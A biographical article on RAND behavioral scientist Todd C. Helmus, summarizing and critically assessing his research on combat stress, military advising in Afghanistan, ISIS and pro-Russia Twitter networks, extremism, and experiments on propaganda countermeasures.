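# Todd C. Helmus: RAND behavioral scientist on propaganda, extremism and deepfakes

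## Career, collaborators and present role

Todd C. Helmus is an American behavioral scientist who studies how governments, armies and extremist groups try to influence people, and which countermeasures work. He holds a doctorate in clinical psychology and has spent most of his career at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization based in Santa Monica, California, whose largest client is the US government. He first studied combat stress there, and later military persuasion, Islamic State (ISIS) supporters on Twitter and Russian propaganda. In 2022 he turned to deepfakes, AI-made video, audio and images that appear to show things that never happened.

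Helmus has consulted for the US Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, according to the biography in NSI's *The Ukrainian Army is Leveraging Online Influencers. Can the U.S. Military?* (2023), the record of a talk he gave that June. NSI is a research company that runs a speaker series for a Pentagon analysis program. It also hosted his November 2022 talk on deepfakes (NSI, 2022). That December, he spoke about whether national security communication campaigns work, using public health campaigns as a comparison (NSI, *Do National Security Communication Campaigns Work?*, 2022). In September 2021, he briefed journalists on Russian disinformation for the National Press Foundation.

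### Five terms

An influence operation is an organized effort to change what a chosen audience thinks, feels or does, often with its source hidden. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive, while misinformation is false content spread without that intent. The same false story can be disinformation when its inventor posts it and misinformation when a reader passes it on in good faith. Usage varies. *Breaking the Cycle*, a strategy paper on foreign influence from the Institute for the Study of Diplomacy for the next US administration, uses intent to cause harm as the test rather than intent to deceive.

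Propaganda is content, true or false, that people spread to advance a cause or a government's aims. Strategic communications are the US military and government's planned use of messages and actions to win support from audiences abroad.

Helmus's 2023 talk on Ukraine included an example of truthful propaganda. On May 11, 2022, Ukraine's defense ministry tweeted the results of an artillery strike on a Russian pontoon crossing of the Siverskyi Donets river, drawing more than 14,000 likes. The same day, a Ukrainian soldier who described himself as an explosives specialist posted a thread about his part in the attack. Helmus argued that such posts had helped Ukraine outdo Russia in the contest of narratives, and at almost no cost, because most people posted unprompted. He thought American forces might benefit from similar posts, for instance in recruitment, if they trained soldiers in what not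 to post and let them complain occasionally about a bad day.

According to NSI, he also conceded that researchers had not been able to confirm empirically that the Ukrainian posts had the effect officials claimed. The case for copying Ukraine rested on officials' testimony and on an analogy with companies that turn employees into brand ambassadors. Much of his research faces the same difficulty, because counting what people post is far easier than showing that it changed anyone's mind.

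### From diazepam to combat stress

Before he turned to propaganda, Helmus studied drug use and addiction treatment. His entry in Neurotree, an online family tree of academic researchers, lists a 2002 doctorate from Wayne State University in Detroit, supervised by Chris-Ellyn Johanson. His thesis was on the reinforcing properties of diazepam, the sedative sold as Valium (roughly, how much taking it makes a person want to take it again), in socially anxious people under conditions that provoked anxiety. He published work on the question with Johanson and Manuel Tancer in 2005. A 2003 paper he co-wrote, also listed in Neurotree, was about using contingency management, a method that rewards wanted behavior, to get patients at a methadone clinic to arrive at counseling on time.

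Helmus arrived at RAND with experience testing interventions on people, but for years he made little use of it in his best-known work there. His early RAND studies rely mainly on interviews and existing literature, and his experiment on Russian propaganda did not appear until 2020.

Helmus was working with RAND by 2004, when he and Russell Glenn, RAND's specialist in urban warfare, published *Steeling the mind* (Helmus and Glenn, 2004). The 150-page book reviews what psychiatrists and armies knew about combat stress reactions, the breakdowns that take soldiers out of action without a physical wound. They wrote it for the US Army, which worried that fighting in cities would produce more such casualties. It covers the history of combat psychiatry and the causes, treatment and prevention of what soldiers call battle fatigue, with one chapter on whether fighting in cities raises the risk.

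Summaries of RAND's *Steeling the Mind* differ on whether stress losses are higher in cities. Such losses "may be accentuated" there, according to a library catalogue, but are "not necessarily higher" than on other terrain, according to RAND's sales page for the book.

Separate work supports the second version. In 2018 the Dupuy Institute, which analyzes records of past battles, posted the findings of *Measuring The Effects Of Combat In Cities, Phase I*, which included that urban terrain appeared to be no more stressful during actual combat than other terrain. In *Category Urban Warfare*, a collection of posts, the institute also takes credit for making RAND revise its work on the subject and prepare a parallel report. The institute does not name the RAND report, so a link to the Helmus and Glenn book is plausible but unproven. For a commander, the finding on stress means preparing to prevent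 and treat stress casualties in a city, as anywhere else, without assuming they will be unusually common there.

### Iraq and Afghanistan

Helmus advised American commanders in Iraq in 2008 and in Afghanistan in 2010–2011. The dates come from the National Press Foundation. Other biographies mention the deployments without dating them, and none of the biographies names the commands or describes his duties. He is a "deployed advisor" in the Eradicate Hate Global Summit's 2022 speaker biography, *Todd Helmus*, and a "deployed analyst" in NSI's 2023 biography.

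His later research on Afghanistan is much better documented. It covered the foreign troops who were training Afghan special operations forces, the elite units for raids and counterterrorism. In February and March 2013, a RAND team visited training sites with mentors from the United States, Lithuania, Romania, Australia, Norway and the United Kingdom. *Building Special Operations Partnerships in Afghanistan and Beyond* (Long, Helmus and colleagues, 2015) combined those visits with case studies of Iraq and Colombia.

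They concluded that the coalition had put battlefield results ahead of building Afghan units that could last. Foreign forces supplied the helicopters and much of the intelligence, and most of that support was due to end after 2014. The Afghan fighting units had grown much faster than the supply, aircraft and intelligence capabilities needed to support them. The team advised commanders to build those capabilities earlier, accept slower growth in fighting units, and give partner forces only equipment they could sustain by themselves.

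They recorded that Afghan supply officers often got no reply to requests they sent to higher headquarters, so mentors began contacting a fellow mentor there, who made sure the request reached the right Afghan. This worked, but it depended on mentors who were about to leave.

Helmus returned to the subject that autumn as sole author of *Advising the Command* (2015). It examined the Special Operations Advisory Groups, small teams that the coalition's special operations command had set up in 2013 to advise the headquarters of the Afghan units instead of the troops in the field. He drew on more than 50 interviews, the great majority with officers ranking from captain to colonel or equivalent. The interviewees included American special forces and Navy SEALs as well as British, Norwegian and Australian personnel.

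Time was the main obstacle. Advisers told him that it took one to three months to build a working relationship with an Afghan counterpart, and many advisers were on six-month tours. Afghans grew tired of the turnover, and one adviser estimated that a six-month tour allowed about four months of real work. Distance was another obstacle. The advisers to the Afghan aviation wing shared a building with their counterparts, but when a training team moved a few hundred yards to the airfield, it shared fewer of the meals that had held the relationship together. The small team advising the local police had to drive into downtown Kabul for every meeting, and a single trip could take up nearly half its staff.

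Helmus's central advice to advisers was to ask questions instead of offering solutions. He wrote that advisers naturally propose answers, but that these tend to be too Western, win little local commitment and deprive the Afghans of practice in solving problems. He preferred calibrated questions that start from the counterpart's goals. He had watched a Norwegian officer use this approach in ministry offices. The officer let officials talk about whatever they liked, drew them out with open-ended questions, and raised his own agenda only when they had finished. Helmus also recommended yearlong tours for key advisers, written handovers, and a revival of the six-week course that the US military had run for advisers during the Vietnam War.

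Helmus acknowledges two limitations of the 2015 report. He did not have time to interview Afghans, so the study records what advisers believed their counterparts thought of them. The study also relies on advisers' accounts of their own work, so he could not tell whether the practices he recommends improved the Afghan forces more than any alternative would have. The report is still a good guide to what experienced advisers thought they had learned.

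### RAND and its sponsors

RAND describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan, and sponsors commission much of its research. It does a large part of its defense work through federally funded research and development centers, which are private organizations that do research for the government under long-term contracts. Helmus has worked in at least two of them. The Army sponsors the Arroyo Center, which published the combat stress book. The National Defense Research Institute's sponsors include the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the defense intelligence agencies. An individual command may pay for a particular study there, as with Helmus's 2007 study of what the military could learn from marketing, which RAND prepared for US Joint Forces Command. RAND also accepts charitable donations.

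The arrangement gives a researcher access that few university scholars could get, including dozens of officers willing to talk in the middle of a war. It also lets a sponsor influence a study just by choosing the question. The special operations command in Afghanistan paid for *Advising the Command*, a study of its own advisory teams, and wanted to know how to advise better. Whether advising those headquarters was worth the effort was outside the assignment. Helmus thanks a serving brigadier general and a serving lieutenant colonel for early critiques of the manuscript, and the two formal reviewers were a retired Army colonel and Susan Everingham. None of this suggests that the command dictated the findings. RAND sends its research reports through peer review and states that they do not necessarily reflect its sponsors' opinions.

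### Collaborators

RAND studies usually have several authors, and Helmus's co-authors have changed with his subjects. Early on, he worked with Glenn, who had also co-directed a RAND project on urban operations, and Christopher Paul, a sociologist who specializes in military information operations. The three wrote the 2007 marketing study together and also worked on a report on urban operations in Iraq and Afghanistan that year.

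When Helmus began studying social media, he needed people who could handle large amounts of data. Elizabeth Bodine-Baron, an engineer by training, maps who connects to whom online and which clusters form. She led the 2016 study of ISIS supporters and opponents on Twitter, with Helmus as second author, and the two worked together again on Russian influence in 2018. William Marcellino analyzes language at scale. He co-wrote the 2018 study of Russian activity on social media and led a 2021 project, with Helmus, on detecting conspiracy theories online. For the 2020 propaganda experiment, Helmus worked with James Marrone, Marek Posard and Danielle Schlang. Posard later led a team of five, including Helmus, that wrote a short commentary for RAND's social and economic division.

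Helmus has had few co-authors in his work on AI. He wrote his 2022 primer on deepfakes alone. He wrote a 2024 paper on generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, audio or video) with Bilva Chandra, then a technology and security policy fellow at RAND.

Helmus's colleagues have published a good deal on neighboring topics without him, and this work is easy to misattribute to him. Paul wrote the widely cited 2016 paper on Russia's "firehose of falsehood" with Miriam Matthews. Marcellino works on AI and disinformation, according to TIME's *Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Bill Marcellino*. His co-author there, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, is a RAND specialist in Chinese manipulation of social media. The two also led RAND's 2023 paper on generative AI and social media manipulation.

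### Present role

Helmus is probably still at RAND, though the evidence may be out of date. The McCain Institute's *Dr. Todd Helmus*, a biography online in February 2026, lists him as a senior behavioral scientist at RAND and professor of policy analysis at the Pardee RAND Graduate School. But the page is undated, and its text is nearly identical to a biography NSI published in June 2023. The school's name also suggests that the text is old, since RAND staff titles in 2026 refer to the RAND School of Public Policy.

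Other sources do not settle whether Helmus is still at RAND. In November 2026, the Eradicate Hate Global Summit's website still listed him there, above the biography for its 2022 meeting. A social media profile captured in December 2025 lists no employer. Web and news searches found no report from later in 2026 of a new post or a departure, but this is weak evidence either way. The 2024 paper with Chandra is firmer evidence that he was at RAND in April of that year.

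## Interviews and social media data on military persuasion, ISIS and Russia

Between 2007 and 2021, Helmus worked on four non-experimental RAND studies that relied on interviews, tweets or both. The earliest grew out of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where American commanders needed the support of civilians who had little reason to trust them.

### Marketing to civilians in war zones

In RAND's *Enlisting Madison Avenue* (2007), Helmus, Christopher Paul and Russell Glenn asked whether marketing techniques could help American forces win over local people. They interviewed more than 30 current and former military and defense staff in public affairs, civil affairs and psychological operations, and more than 25 marketing practitioners in business and universities. They also drew on over 100 interviews from earlier research on urban operations.

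Marketers divide a market into segments, groups of customers with similar wants, and then pick the ones worth pursuing. The three authors suggested doing the same with civilians, dividing them chiefly by how they felt about the coalition, but also by education, taste for Western products and readiness to share opinions. Their example gave hypothetical figures for five groups, from "die-hards", 10 percent of whom felt positively about the coalition, to "bandwagons", at 80 percent. A commander might decide to leave the die-hards and the "skeptics" alone and concentrate on the other three groups.

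The next tool is positioning, which means choosing one promise that the audience cares about and the seller can keep. The insurer State Farm learned that its customers wanted help when something went wrong, so it promised to be a good neighbor. An army would promise a future for the country, such as security or an elected government. Bobby Calder, a marketing professor, told Helmus that 70 to 80 in-depth interviews might be enough to find a suitable promise in a place the size of Iraq.

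The authors use "brand" to mean everything people associate with a name, and people form those associations at every point of contact. The US military had built a brand around overwhelming force, which suited a contest with enemy states but not an occupation in which soldiers needed villagers to bring them information.

This is why the authors stress matching deeds to words. They retell a translator's story from Amarah, Iraq, about a driver at a checkpoint. Soldiers shouted at him in English to stay in his car, but he did not understand. When he opened the door, they shot him dead. Leaflets about American goodwill could not outweigh such a shooting. The authors contrast this with an account that an infantry major gave Glenn and Helmus at Bagram, Afghanistan, in February 2004. His unit had stayed near one town for five weeks, and residents began to bring in weapons and information. After his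 soldiers hit a mine near another town, the unit considered canceling a planned medical visit as a punishment, but went ahead with it.

The practical advice drawn from such cases is for commanders to explain why a raid was necessary, repair what it damaged, deal with complaints quickly, promise only what they can deliver, and admit mistakes early. In RAND's 2007 press release, Helmus said that "words alone won't win public support".

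Comparing civilians to customers works best as an argument for listening to them. Surveys, complaint lines and advisory boards are useful to anyone who serves a population, even one that isn't buying anything. But shoppers can switch brands without risk, whereas Iraqis who helped American troops risked retribution from insurgents. Iraqis who wanted nothing to do with the troops still met them at checkpoints. Helmus and his coauthors recognized the danger of retribution and urged commanders to pursue the people who inflicted it.

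A company can also change its product until people want it, but an army has much less freedom to do so. The authors required any promise to civilians to fit American interests and values, though they noted a reviewer's objection that the promise should depend on the audience alone. They also cited a 2004 Zogby poll in which people in most of the Arab countries surveyed liked American products, education and people, but many disliked American policy on Iraq and the Palestinians. If people object to the policy, better branding will not help much. A commander also has no sales figures. The nearest substitute is an opinion survey, and the authors noted doubts about the accuracy of surveys in dangerous places.

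A public diplomacy blogger recommended the book in MountainRunner's *Enlisting Madison Avenue by RAND* (2007) but found little groundbreaking in its account of the problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Military Meets Madison Avenue* noted that many in the military might find it odd to sell counterinsurgency like Coke Zero.

The book's larger weakness is its evidence. The interviews record what officers and marketers remembered and believed had worked. The book does not compare units that used these methods with units that did not, so its ideas are plausible, and some are very sensible, but there is no measure of how much any of them would achieve.

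### ISIS supporters and opponents on Twitter

Helmus and his colleagues later used social media to follow an argument as it happened. In *Examining ISIS Support and Opposition Networks on Twitter*, Bodine-Baron, Helmus and colleagues (2016) asked how to tell ISIS supporters from opponents, what each side discussed, and how the two were connected. They collected 23 million Arabic-language tweets that mentioned the group, from 771,321 accounts, beginning in July 2014, just after ISIS declared a caliphate.

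The team classified accounts only by the name they used for ISIS. The group wanted to be called "the Islamic State" and objected to "Daesh", an acronym of its older Arabic name that carries a note of contempt. The team counted an account as a supporter if more than 80 percent of its tweets in the sample used "the Islamic State", and as an opponent if more than 80 percent used "Daesh".

To check this rule, they compared the language of the two groups with RAND-Lex, RAND's own text analysis software. The program looks for words that are unexpectedly common in one body of text (the target) when set against another (the baseline). For each word it calculates a score:

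L = 2 × [f₁ × ln(f₁ / E₁) + f₂ × ln(f₂ / E₂)]

Here f₁ and f₂ are the number of times the word appears in the target and the baseline. E₁ and E₂ are the counts we would expect if the word were equally common in both. Suppose a word appears 100 times in a target of one million words and 100 times in a baseline of nine million. The expected counts are 20 and 180, and the score is about 204. A score above 6.63 is statistically significant. With hundreds of millions of words, almost every word passes that test, so the team looked only at words scoring above 16,000.

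The results supported the rule. Accounts that used the full name wrote of "lions of the Islamic State" and "soldiers of the caliphate", while those that used Daesh wrote of "dogs of fire" and of Kharijites, an early Islamic sect whose name is used as an insult for extremists.

By this measure, 471,492 accounts opposed ISIS and 75,946 supported it, a ratio of about six to one. About 224,000 accounts, or 29 percent of the RAND sample, belonged to neither group. On an average day, about 20,000 opponents and 2,000 supporters tweeted, a ratio of about ten to one. CSMaP's *The Islamic State's Battle for the Global Twittersphere* (2015), a New York University study of 28 million tweets, also found far more content against ISIS than for it.

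Supporters tweeted more per account than opponents. The report gives averages of 60 tweets a day for each supporter and 40 for each opponent, but "a day" looks like a mistake. The sample held about 4.5 million supporting tweets and 18.8 million opposing ones, or 59 and 40 per account over the whole period. Dividing average daily tweets by the number of accounts active on a typical day gives roughly seven for a supporter and three for an opponent, so supporters still posted more.

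Besides sorting accounts into two camps, the team built a network to see who talked to whom. Each account was a point, and a link joined two accounts when one mentioned or retweeted the other. There were about 3.3 million links, weighted more heavily for more mentions. The team then ran a standard algorithm to find communities, which are groups with many links inside them and few to the outside. It found 21,442, most of them tiny. The team kept the 36 with more than 100 members, treated each as a single point, and ran the algorithm again, which produced four large blocs.

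RAND-Lex then showed what was distinctive about each bloc's language, and the team named them accordingly:

| Bloc | Accounts | Attitude to ISIS |
|---|---|---|
| Sunni states | 379,778 | Mostly hostile, divided by country |
| Shia | 115,934 | Hostile |
| Syrian mujahideen (rebels against the Assad regime) | 79,480 | Mixed |
| ISIS supporters | 72,457 | Supportive |

The Sunni bloc was the most fragmented. Egyptians talked about Egypt and the Muslim Brotherhood, while Jordanians talked about the pilot whom ISIS had burned alive. The Syrian rebel bloc sat between the ISIS supporters and much of the opposition, so the team thought the bloc's members might be able to reach people whom outsiders could not.

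Bodine-Baron and colleagues advised governments to tailor messages to each community and to offer social media training to influential opponents of ISIS. They warned that trainees would have to be chosen carefully because those opponents included al-Qaeda. A follow-up paper, RAND's *Empowering ISIS Opponents on Twitter*, developed the idea of working with influential users. The team also urged Twitter to keep suspending ISIS accounts. According to Government Technology, a trade publication, the company had removed more than 360,000 since 2015.

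The naming rule is better at finding ISIS supporters than opponents. Bodine-Baron and colleagues cite a smaller 2015 study by Magdy, Darwish and Weber, who relied more on manual checking. In that study, 93.1 percent of tweets from people who favored the full name supported ISIS. Of the tweets from people who favored the acronym, 77.3 percent opposed ISIS, 7.5 percent supported it, and the rest were neutral or spam. If the same error rate held in the RAND sample, about 1.4 million of the tweets counted as opposing ISIS supported it, a large number compared with the 4.5 million counted as supportive.

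In the team's own data, about 80 percent of the 55,439 accounts in the Saudi community mostly used the term "Daesh", yet the community's dominant themes were pro-ISIS. ISIS supporters sometimes use their opponents' hashtags so that those opponents see their content. The authors concluded that researchers should combine several methods, and the Saudi result shows why a person still has to read some of the tweets.

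The counts also measure accounts rather than people. ISIS supporters often kept spare accounts in case of suspension, some of the Sunni traffic was spam, and only a small minority of Arabs used Twitter. The number of active supporters fell from about 2,000 a day in early April 2015 to 1,300 by the end of May, but the team could not tell whether this reflected disgust at ISIS atrocities or Twitter's suspensions. Suspended supporters disappear from the data even if their views have not changed, and a large number of hostile tweets does not mean that anyone on the other side was persuaded.

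### Pro-Russia accounts in Eastern Europe

The next study applied much the same tools to a harder problem, because no single word identifies pro-Russia accounts. *Russian Social Media Influence* (Helmus, Bodine-Baron and colleagues, 2018) examined how Russian propaganda worked on social media in the countries on Russia's western border, how much effect it had, and how Western governments could respond. A technology office in the Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the work.

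They did not know which search terms would reveal propaganda, so they collected tweets without filtering by search term. Their sample held 22,825,114 Russian-language tweets from May to July 2016, from 512,143 accounts whose profiles placed them in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus, Ukraine or Moldova. They built a network of mentions, and the same algorithm found 7,773 communities in it. A second pass produced two large blocs.

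Using RAND-Lex, the team could easily set aside one of these blocs, whose distinctive words were everyday ones such as "me" and "when", along with the name of the South Korean boy band BTS. The other bloc's distinctive words included Ukraine, Russia, Crimea and "news". The team picked ten of its most central communities, and a Russian linguist labeled each one after reading lists of its unusually common words and phrases. Several were not political, including sports fans and people who swapped tips about gadgets. Two were arguing over the war in Ukraine, a pro-Russia community of 40,942 accounts and a pro-Ukraine community of 38,783.

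The team used network analysis to find which accounts clustered together and language analysis to find what each cluster cared about. The resulting labels describe communities as a whole. The team assigned an account to the pro-Russia group based on whom it mentioned and who mentioned it, without checking its owner's opinions. The label also doesn't mean that Moscow ran the account. Experts the team interviewed said that many activists and websites spread pro-Russia content without any obvious support from the Russian state, which made the covert accounts harder to find.

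The team then tried to estimate how far the pro-Russia community's way of talking had spread. They built a profile of its typical language and compared it with the tweets of eight panels of 2,200 to 2,600 ordinary users each, in six parts of Ukraine and in Minsk and Riga. In Crimea and Donetsk, 15 percent of users matched the profile. The share fell with distance from the areas under Russian influence. Helmus and colleagues considered 15 percent high because they had designed the test to be conservative.

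They called the method resonance analysis, and it assumes that people who write like a group of partisans share that group's beliefs. That may often be true, but it does not show that the beliefs came from propaganda, since people in Crimea and Donetsk could have held them already or picked them up from television or neighbors. The dates are also a problem, because the panels' tweets run from August 2015 to May 2016, mostly before the three months in which the team identified the pro-Russia community. A single match in vocabulary cannot distinguish influence from agreement, though the method might be useful for tracking a change over time, as the authors proposed.

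Twitter was also a minor platform in the region. In Ukraine, 14 percent of people used it, compared with 66 percent for the Russian network VKontakte, and in Estonia only 2 percent did. The authors chose it because its data were public. They argued that people who are influential on Twitter are likely to be influential elsewhere, which is reasonable, but they did not test this.

Helmus and his colleagues interviewed more than 40 experts and officials for the policy half of the study, some of them on visits to Stuttgart, Estonia and Latvia in January 2017. These interviews are more useful than the tweets for understanding Russia's advantages. Some host countries had refused citizenship to Russian speakers descended from Soviet-era migrants, which gave Moscow a sympathetic audience. Policies that favored national languages made it harder for governments to address these people in Russian, and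 Russian television dominated in the Baltic states. Heavy-handed anti-Russia messages could backfire because many people distrusted Western propaganda as well.

The authors wanted Western governments and their partners to flag or block Russian propaganda quickly, for instance by placing corrective videos in the search results for false stories. They recommended paying for better local programs in Russian, training journalists, and explaining why NATO had stationed troops in the Baltics. They also proposed media literacy training, which teaches people to question sources and judge whether content is credible. Helmus later tested this kind of training in his experiment on Russian memes. He presented the study to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on August 1, 2018, in testimony also titled *Russian Social Media Influence* (2018).

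### Former extremists and their families

Helmus and his colleagues returned to interviews for *Violent Extremism in America* (2021) because tweets cannot show why a particular person joined a movement or left it. Ryan Andrew Brown, a RAND social scientist, led the team of seven, which also included Rajeev Ramchand, Alina Palimaru, Sarah Weilant, Ashley Rhoades and Liisa Hiatt.

They interviewed 36 former extremists, relatives and friends about 32 cases, 24 involving white supremacists and eight involving Islamic extremists. RAND's slides (2021) for a talk by Brown and Helmus describe the approach as modeled on "psychological autopsies", in which suicide researchers reconstruct a dead person's state of mind by talking to people who knew them. Relatives can describe an extremist's earlier life, which the extremist may have forgotten or may prefer to tell differently.

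Money trouble came up in 22 of the 32 cases. One former white supremacist had spent 11 years in the military and expected to find work as a contractor on a base. When he found none, he decided to blame Black people. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department research agency that supported the study, also lists mental health problems and experiences of victimization or stigma. More than half of the former extremists had gone through what the team called a reorienting event, a dramatic or traumatic experience that pushed them to drop their old views and take up radical ones. Propaganda, whether online, in music or in books, figured in more than two-thirds of the sample, according to *Symposium #20*, an event page from the University of Texas at El Paso.

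HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that the most effective measures for helping people leave extremism were mental health care, media literacy and places where people from different cultural groups could meet, and that harsh law enforcement was the least effective. It called these methods "tested", which is too strong, because the interviewees could say what had or had not helped in the cases they knew, but the team did not try out any of the measures. RAND's release, *Radicalization to extremist ideologies is often triggered by negative life events* (2021), is more cautious. It recommended that researchers locate the places where radicalization is most common, that education and outreach help people recognize the signs, and that messages meant to draw people out be better timed.

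Helmus, Brown and Ramchand applied some of these ideas to the armed forces in *Bum-Rushing Extremists From the Military Might Not Help* (2021), published in Defense One two months after the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. They argued against dismissing extremists quickly and automatically. Their main source was Jeff Schoep, who led the neo-Nazi National Socialist Movement for 25 years and quit in 2019.

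Schoep told them that his group had recruited around military bases because it expected a race war and wanted people with training. It offered veterans ranks, uniforms and the comradeship they missed. In 2008 it replaced the swastika flag with the American flag, and recruitment increased. By his estimate, the share of members with military experience rose from 15 percent to almost half. He argued that extremists already feel persecuted, so a discharge confirms what their new friends have told them. He favored combining "repercussions" with counseling and meetings where soldiers hear from people harmed by racism.

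The argument fits the interviews fairly well. A discharge can bring both unemployment and humiliation, which appear often in the 32 cases. CERL's *Draft Briefing Memorandum Domestic Violent Extremism in the United States Military* (2022), from an ethics and law center at the University of Pennsylvania, also lists discharging known extremists among practices that may raise the risk. But Schoep gave evidence that keeping an extremist in uniform can do harm too. He said that new members tend to drop hints to see whether the soldiers next to them agree.

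The Defense One article acknowledges that Schoep offered only one perspective, but it also says he helped the researchers find 24 former extremists to interview, which matches the number of white supremacist cases in the full study. Schoep now runs an organization that helps people leave such groups, so his contacts probably lean toward people who left, regret their involvement and believe in counseling. They are less likely to include people who were arrested and gave up quietly, or who never left.

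The interviews also rest on memory, and someone who has renounced a movement has reason to blame misfortune for joining it. Most people who lose a job or suffer a trauma never join an extremist group, and without a comparison group the study cannot show how much such experiences raise the odds. The advice on discharge has the same gap, because the study did not compare service members whom the military threw out with similar ones who stayed and received counseling.

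## Experiments and surveys on propaganda and extremism

Randomized experiments can test whether propaganda and the messages meant to counter it affect the people who see them, which Helmus could not learn from interviews or tweets. These experiments assign people to conditions by chance, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the conditions. In 2020 Helmus and three RAND colleagues published such an experiment on Russian propaganda. His 2018 evaluation of online advertising against extremism and his 2023 survey of veterans provide weaker evidence of cause and effect, though each answers a narrower question fairly well.

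### Russian memes and American partisans

RAND's *Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark* (2020) was among the first randomized trials to use actual Russian propaganda. The team showed American social media users memes from Russia's campaign to influence US voters in 2016. Some leaned left, some leaned right, and some were patriotic memes that the researchers labeled "pro-U.S."

The team randomly assigned participants to different conditions. Some saw the memes with the source hidden, as Facebook or Twitter users would have in 2016. The team told others that the memes were Russian. A third group watched a media literacy video from IREX, a nonprofit that runs media education programs and was RAND's partner in the study. The video messages took less than two minutes to watch. Participants then reported how the memes made them feel and whether they would "like" or share them.

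The team also sorted participants by where they got their news. The "Partisan Left" group leaned left and read the New York Times. The "Partisan Right" group leaned right and relied on Fox News or outlets further to the right.

When the source was hidden, both partisan groups reacted strongly to Russian memes that matched their politics, and people who had a strongly positive emotional reaction were more likely to report liking or sharing the meme. This is the experiment's clearest result, but one would expect the same of almost any partisan meme, including one made in the United States. The team had shown that the Russian material was competent, which matters because badly made propaganda would have been easy to ignore.

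The countermeasures had patchier effects:

| Group | Naming the Russian source | Media literacy video |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | Fewer positive emotional reactions to memes that matched their views; fewer likes for pro-U.S. memes only | No clear effect reported |
| Partisan Left | Weaker emotional reactions and fewer likes for memes that matched their views | No clear effect reported |
| Partisan Right | Weaker emotional reactions and fewer likes for memes that matched their views | Fewer likes for pro-U.S. and right-leaning memes |

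Labels changed feelings more reliably than they changed what people said they would do. In the full sample, the only statistically significant effect on liking or sharing was a drop in likes for pro-U.S. memes. The memes were aimed at partisans, so the results for that group are more encouraging, but they also call for more caution, because a study that tests several groups, kinds of meme and outcomes will find some differences by chance. Another trial would have to repeat these results before anyone based a policy on them.

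The only effect size comes from IREX's own account of the study, which reported that partisan users on the right and left were 8 to 17 percent less likely to like a Russian meme after seeing the media literacy messages. IREX did not specify whether these figures are relative reductions or percentage points. If 30 people in 100 would otherwise have liked a meme, a relative reduction would leave 25 to 28 who did, while a reduction in percentage points would leave 13 to 22. RAND, by contrast, reported an effect of the video only on the partisan right. RAND's narrower result is safer to use because IREX had developed the messages.

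Helmus described the results rather broadly in a February 2021 talk. According to NSI (2021), he said that Americans of every political affiliation reacted negatively when they learned that a meme was Russian, even if it supported their beliefs. That is close to the finding on emotions, but it does not mean that labels stopped people of every affiliation from sharing the memes.

Labeling a meme also requires knowing where it came from. Helmus's 2018 study of pro-Russia accounts had found that covert accounts were hard to distinguish from those of sincere supporters. IREX pointed out that a false story has often reached its audience before anyone identifies it. The RAND team suggested a browser plug-in that would identify state-sponsored posts or, failing that, a general warning that foreign governments spread such material. They also proposed that researchers test inoculation, which shows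 people a weakened propaganda meme with instructions for refuting it.

The following year, RAND informally tested the general warning in focus groups and interviews for *Countering Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* (Posard, Reininger and Helmus, 2021). Participants saw Russian memes and a public service announcement from the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, which warned of election interference without favoring a party. Most participants had assumed that the memes were American. Most also liked the announcement, and it seemed especially relevant to them once they learned that the memes were Russian.

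That order of events is a problem for the recommendation. People who think a meme came from a neighbor have little reason to apply a warning about Russia to it, and the announcement made the strongest impression when an interviewer had just told them the truth about the source. Posard and colleagues still advised California, which had asked for the research, to have social media companies flag foreign political content, and advised officials to release simple announcements during election cycles. The two measures probably work better together than the announcement alone, though focus groups cannot establish that.

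### Advertising to people who search for extremism

Two years before the meme experiment, Helmus and Kurt Klein published *Assessing Outcomes of Online Campaigns Countering Violent Extremism* (2018). Such campaigns use means other than force to keep people from joining or supporting violent groups. The report's case study was the Redirect Method, which the European Commission's *The Redirect Method* (2023) describes as an open-source way of using targeted advertising to reach people who search for harmful content.

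The program's staff draw up a list of search terms that suggest sympathy for a violent group. When someone searches for one of those terms, an advertisement appears with the results. Its text does not dispute the searcher's views or disclose its purpose. Clicking it leads to videos that undercut the group's claims. The staff can count how often the advertisement appeared, how often people clicked it, and how long they watched.

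Helmus and Klein found that the advertisements reached people searching for violent jihadist and violent far-right material, and that these people clicked at about the rate advertisers normally expect. The program could not work without clicks, and it was not obvious that someone looking for ISIS videos would accept a substitute.

A click is still only evidence of curiosity, since potential recruits, students, reporters and worried parents all type similar search terms. Viewing time is a little more informative because people tend to leave a video that bores them. But a total of ten hours could mean that 20 people watched for half an hour each or that 600 people left after a minute. Even a viewer who stays to the end may be collecting arguments against the video. These figures also don't include what the person searched for the next day.

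Helmus and Klein therefore treated the results as a limited evaluation of the program's delivery and called for research on its effects. Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* likewise concluded that evaluators should look for changes in the beliefs and behavior of potential sympathizers. According to *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech*, most evaluations of messages against extremism rely on limited measures of reach and engagement.

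One remedy is to withhold the messages from some people at random. *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech* describes how Facebook and nongovernmental groups used A/B testing, which compares two randomly chosen sets of users, on people who had engaged with Islamist terrorist content. A search engine could similarly show half its searchers an unrelated advertisement and compare what both halves searched for over the following weeks. But some people in the comparison group might be dangerous, and a program's staff may not want to withhold the messages from them to get a cleaner result.

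Organizations adopted methods of countering extremism faster than they evaluated them. The Washington Institute's *The Search for Extremism* describes a later American project that used the same kind of targeted advertising against both white supremacism and Islamist-inspired extremism. The State Department's Global Engagement Center asked RAND to evaluate counter-extremism programs with randomized trials. RAND's *Evaluating Programs That Counter Violent Extremism* calls such trials the gold standard but says the field has seldom used them.

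### What veterans told a survey

After some veterans took part in the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, many commentators worried that military service made people more open to extremism. Helmus, Ryan Andrew Brown and Rajeev Ramchand had already interviewed former extremists, but those interviews could not show how common extremist views were among people who had never joined such groups. In 2023 the three published *Prevalence of Veteran Support for Extremist Groups and Extremist Beliefs*, a nationally representative survey of almost 1,000 US veterans.

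They compared the answers with earlier polls of the general public:

| View | Veterans | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the Proud Boys, a far-right group | about 4% | 9% |
| Support for Antifa, a loose far-left movement | about 5.5% | 10% |
| Support for political violence | about 18% | 19% |
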